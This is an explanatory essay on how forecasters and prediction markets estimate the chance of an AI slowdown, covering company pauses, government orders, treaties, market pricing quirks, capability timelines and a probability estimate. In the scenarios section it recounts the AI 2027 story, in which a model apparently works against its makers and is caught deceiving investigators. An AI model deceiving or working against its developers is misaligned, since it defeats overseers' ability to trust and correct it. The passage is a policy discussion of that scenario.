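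Anthropic announced its next training delay on November 30, after the deadline. Even if the announcement had come in time, it would have been hard to judge, because the delayed training run had not begun.

All these questions concern one company acting alone, which is weaker than company pacing. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) is closer to company pacing. Forecasters gave a 10% chance that at least three developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026, and the question resolved No. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* sets a higher bar for a month-long pause this year. Its creator requires frontier companies to agree not to advance capabilities, so a month without new releases is not enough.

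### Government orders, laws and treaties

The June order against Anthropic gave traders an actual government restriction to bet on. On June 16, the market price implied a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 would return for American users by June 22, according to The Monexus' *When the model stops* (2026). It did not return by then because the government kept the controls in place until June 30. On June 24, the price of a return by August 31 rose 18 points to 93%, according to Orrery (2026), a site that tracks Polymarket.

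Those prices measured when the public would get the model back, not when government control would end. Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…* (2026), a return counted even if Anthropic still had to exclude customers of some nationalities.

In early July, traders in Orrery's market *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026* put the chance of a second removal at 31%. The first removal was recent, and the administration had not said what would prompt another, which may explain why the estimate seems high for something that had happened only once.

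Questions about laws can be just as loosely tied to a slowdown. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest included a question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order that year. An executive order could resolve that question Yes without slowing AI development, as Trump's June order on voluntary testing might have done.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the strictest criteria. A Yes requires a binding halt or limit on frontier systems, with real enforcement, before 2034. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition, which need not include China, must adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else. The price was 23% in March 2026, but only nine people had traded.

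On a separate Manifold question, traders in February 2025 gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on January 1, 2028. The two forecasts are closer when spread evenly over the time remaining, since 23% becomes about 3.3% a year and 5% becomes about 1.8% a year.

Forecasts of a treaty between the United States and China are higher, partly because the treaty could merely monitor AI development. On Metaculus, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* showed 20% by 2030 and 37% by 2040. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which required only signatures, showed 35% and 71% for the same years. Both columns are headed "Me", so the figures may be one user's forecasts rather than the crowd's.

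| Source and date | What counts as Yes | Chance | Participation | Outcome | Form of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | One of three developers pauses all runs above some size before 2026 | 2.5% | 85 forecasters | No | One company's delay |
| Manifold, February 2025 | Same | 4% | 59 traders | No | One company's delay |
| Metaculus, before 2026 | Three developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | 10% | 58 forecasters | No | Company pacing |
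| ClearMarket, on Kalshi, June 2026 | One of four developers pauses any AI research for safety before 2027 | 10% | About $5,000 | Terms apparently met by September | One company's delay |
| 24/7 Wall St., on Polymarket, October 2026 | Anthropic pauses training by October 31 | 40% | Not reported | Delay announced November 30 | One company's delay |
| The Monexus, on Polymarket, June 16, 2026 | Fable 5 returns by June 22 | 61% | Not reported | No | Order against one model |
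| Orrery, on Polymarket, June 24, 2026 | Fable 5 returns by August 31 | 93% | Not reported | Yes | Order against one model |
| Orrery, on Polymarket, July 2026 | Government removes another Anthropic model in 2026 | 31% | $10,400 | Runs to December 31 | Order against one model |
| Manifold, February 2025 | International pause in effect on January 1, 2028 | 5% | Not reported | Pending | International halt |
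| Manifold, March 2026 | Binding international moratorium before 2034 | 23% | 9 traders | Pending | Binding limit or international halt |
| Metaculus, 2024 | US and China join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI by 2030 | 20% | Not reported | Pending | Possibly none |
| Metaculus, undated | US and China sign such a treaty before 2030 | 35% | 19 forecasters | Pending | Possibly none |

None of these forecasts directly covers a national halt or an American law limiting how fast capabilities may grow.

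### Why prices can mislead

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) explains that markets become more accurate as more people bet. Few people bet on AI policy, however. Astral Codex Ten reported in January that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. On Polymarket, one market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week had drawn $686,000.

By comparison, the Kalshi pause contract had a volume of $27,258 after 14 months, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. ClearMarket later showed a total of only about $5,000, perhaps because it counts volume differently, with $4 traded in the previous 24 hours. On Manifold, three traders put a 25% chance on a major technology company pausing or limiting AI work over safety before 2027. Delaying a product was enough for the question to resolve Yes.

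One determined person can move prices in markets this small. In *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an investor who considers a pause more likely than most people do reports "modestly bidding up" several Manifold markets on the subject. Kalshi bars employees of the listed companies and anyone with important nonpublic information from trading its pause contract. The rule is fair to other traders, but it keeps out the people most likely to know that a pause is coming.

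Prices for distant events can also be too high because traders have to lock up their money. Suppose a market pays no interest and cash elsewhere earns 4% a year. A contract certain to pay $1 in two years is worth 1/1.04² today, or about 92.5 cents. Even someone who knows an event is impossible should therefore pay no more than that for a No contract, so the Yes price can stay near 7.5%.

The same reasoning applies when the event is possible. A trader who puts its probability at *q*, with *T* years to wait, gains by buying Yes only below *q*/1.04ᵀ. Buying No makes sense only when the Yes price is above

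1 − (1 − *q*)/1.04ᵀ.

If the chance is 5% and the wait is two years, those limits are 4.6% and 12.2%. At any price between them, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank.

The moratorium question runs for nearly eight years, so lost interest alone could keep its Yes price as high as 26% even if a moratorium were impossible. The actual price is 23%. Manifold's play money earns no interest, so the calculation doesn't strictly apply there, but its traders may still prefer bets that pay off sooner. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since 2024, which should reduce the effect on its prices. Interest can't explain Polymarket's 40% in October, because three weeks at 4% a year would change the price by only about 0.2 percentage points.

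Traders may also buy Yes as insurance. Someone with a lot of money in AI shares could reasonably pay 12 cents for a contract they think has a 10% chance of paying out, because it would pay out just as their shares were falling.

### Capability timelines as a deadline

Limits on automated AI research would be much less useful if they came after AI was already doing most of that research. Politicians can therefore use forecasts of AI capabilities to estimate roughly how long they have to set limits.

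The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the earliest deadlines. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. But in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in November, all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

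The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it isn't evidence that one won't happen. If a slowdown is plausible, the odds of reaching the milestone by then are lower than the forecast suggests. As a hypothetical example, if the milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the overall chance of it arriving by then is 56%.

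The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before most of the year's incidents.

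If the AI Futures Project is right, the Congress that takes office in January 2027 has about a year to act, which is less than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. If the superforecasters are right, there will be five more presidential elections before the milestone, and slow legislation could still work. Shorter timelines could also raise the chance of a slowdown, because they make an alarming incident before 2029 more likely.

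Metaculus users have also estimated how much an agreement among companies might delay AGI. In *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026*, 15 people expected AGI in May 2030 if three developers jointly committed to limiting capabilities, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The commitment may not account for all of the 25-month difference, because companies might be more willing to promise limits if progress were already slowing.

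### Scenarios and tabletop games

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, has two endings, one of which is a slowdown. In the story, a leak in October 2027 reveals that the leading American company's newest model may be working against its makers. A committee of company leaders and government officials then decides whether to keep using it.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model, investigators catch it deceiving them, and the company goes back to an older model. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give the company much of its American rivals' computing power, and the company then builds a safer superintelligence in 2028. The slowdown lasts only months. It mainly changes which model the company builds on and leaves the company with more chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending in which the company keeps racing, then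 added the slowdown as a more hopeful alternative.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan for a longer slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of one year. This is a recommendation, not a prediction that the two governments will agree to it.

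Such scenarios can quickly become outdated. In an older one, from *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, the United States leads the world toward a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. It assumes that China is at least five years behind and has never trained a model as good as GPT-4. The average gap is now closer to seven months, so China would have far more to give up under such a treaty.

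*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and technology companies and respond to one another's decisions. Races between players were destabilizing, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between those who had strong reasons to compete.

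Games like this can reveal choices that planners have overlooked, but the share of sessions that end in a slowdown is not an estimate of how likely a real one is. The designers decide how dangerous AI is and how quickly it improves, and players don't risk losing a real election or company if they choose badly.

*Financial costs of an AI pause* estimates how the S&P 500 share index would react if an international agency enforced strict limits for two years from the start of 2028, making AI progress five times slower. In the central case, the index drops 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later. The initial drop ranges from 18.9% to 35.9% under different assumptions about how important AI is to the economy and how much its value depends on new training runs.

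The length of the pause has little effect on share prices in this model. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%, apparently because investors also expect slower progress after the pause ends. The model assumes that, without a pause, investors would expect annual economic growth to rise to 30% by 2040. If they expected more ordinary growth, they would have less to lose from a pause. But even a much smaller fall in share prices would put pressure on a president to end a pause early.

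### An illustrative estimate

A rough estimate of the chance of a slowdown multiplies three probabilities:

P(slowdown) = P(trigger) × P(response, given a trigger) × P(effectiveness, given a response)

Suppose a slowdown means a US law or order that begins before January 20, 2029 and delays frontier training across the industry by at least six months. The trigger is a shock larger than any AI incident of 2026. The response is a binding limit on training, and it is effective if it causes the six-month delay. All the inputs in this table are invented.

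| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 25% | 50% | 80% | 1.5% to 4.8% |
| Response | 5% | 15% | 40% | 1% to 8% |
| Effectiveness | 20% | 40% | 70% | 1.5% to 5.3% |
| All three together | 0.25% | 3% | 22% | |

The middle inputs give 3%, but the high inputs together give a result about 90 times that of the low ones, and none of these inputs is absurd. The chance of a response affects the result most because it has the widest range. It is also hard to estimate from history, since the best-known disasters are often the ones that changed the law.

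The chance of an effective slowdown also depends on the number of shocks. If three happened and each had a 6% chance of producing one (the middle response figure multiplied by the middle effectiveness figure), the chance that at least one would do so is about 17%. That assumes the shocks are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Officials who ignored the first might find the second easier to ignore, or they might act only after the second, as American regulators did with the 737 MAX crashes.

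The formula also leaves out a slowdown that happens without a shock, for example because a new president wants to slow AI down. A 2% chance of such a slowdown when no shock occurs would raise the middle estimate from 3% to 4%.
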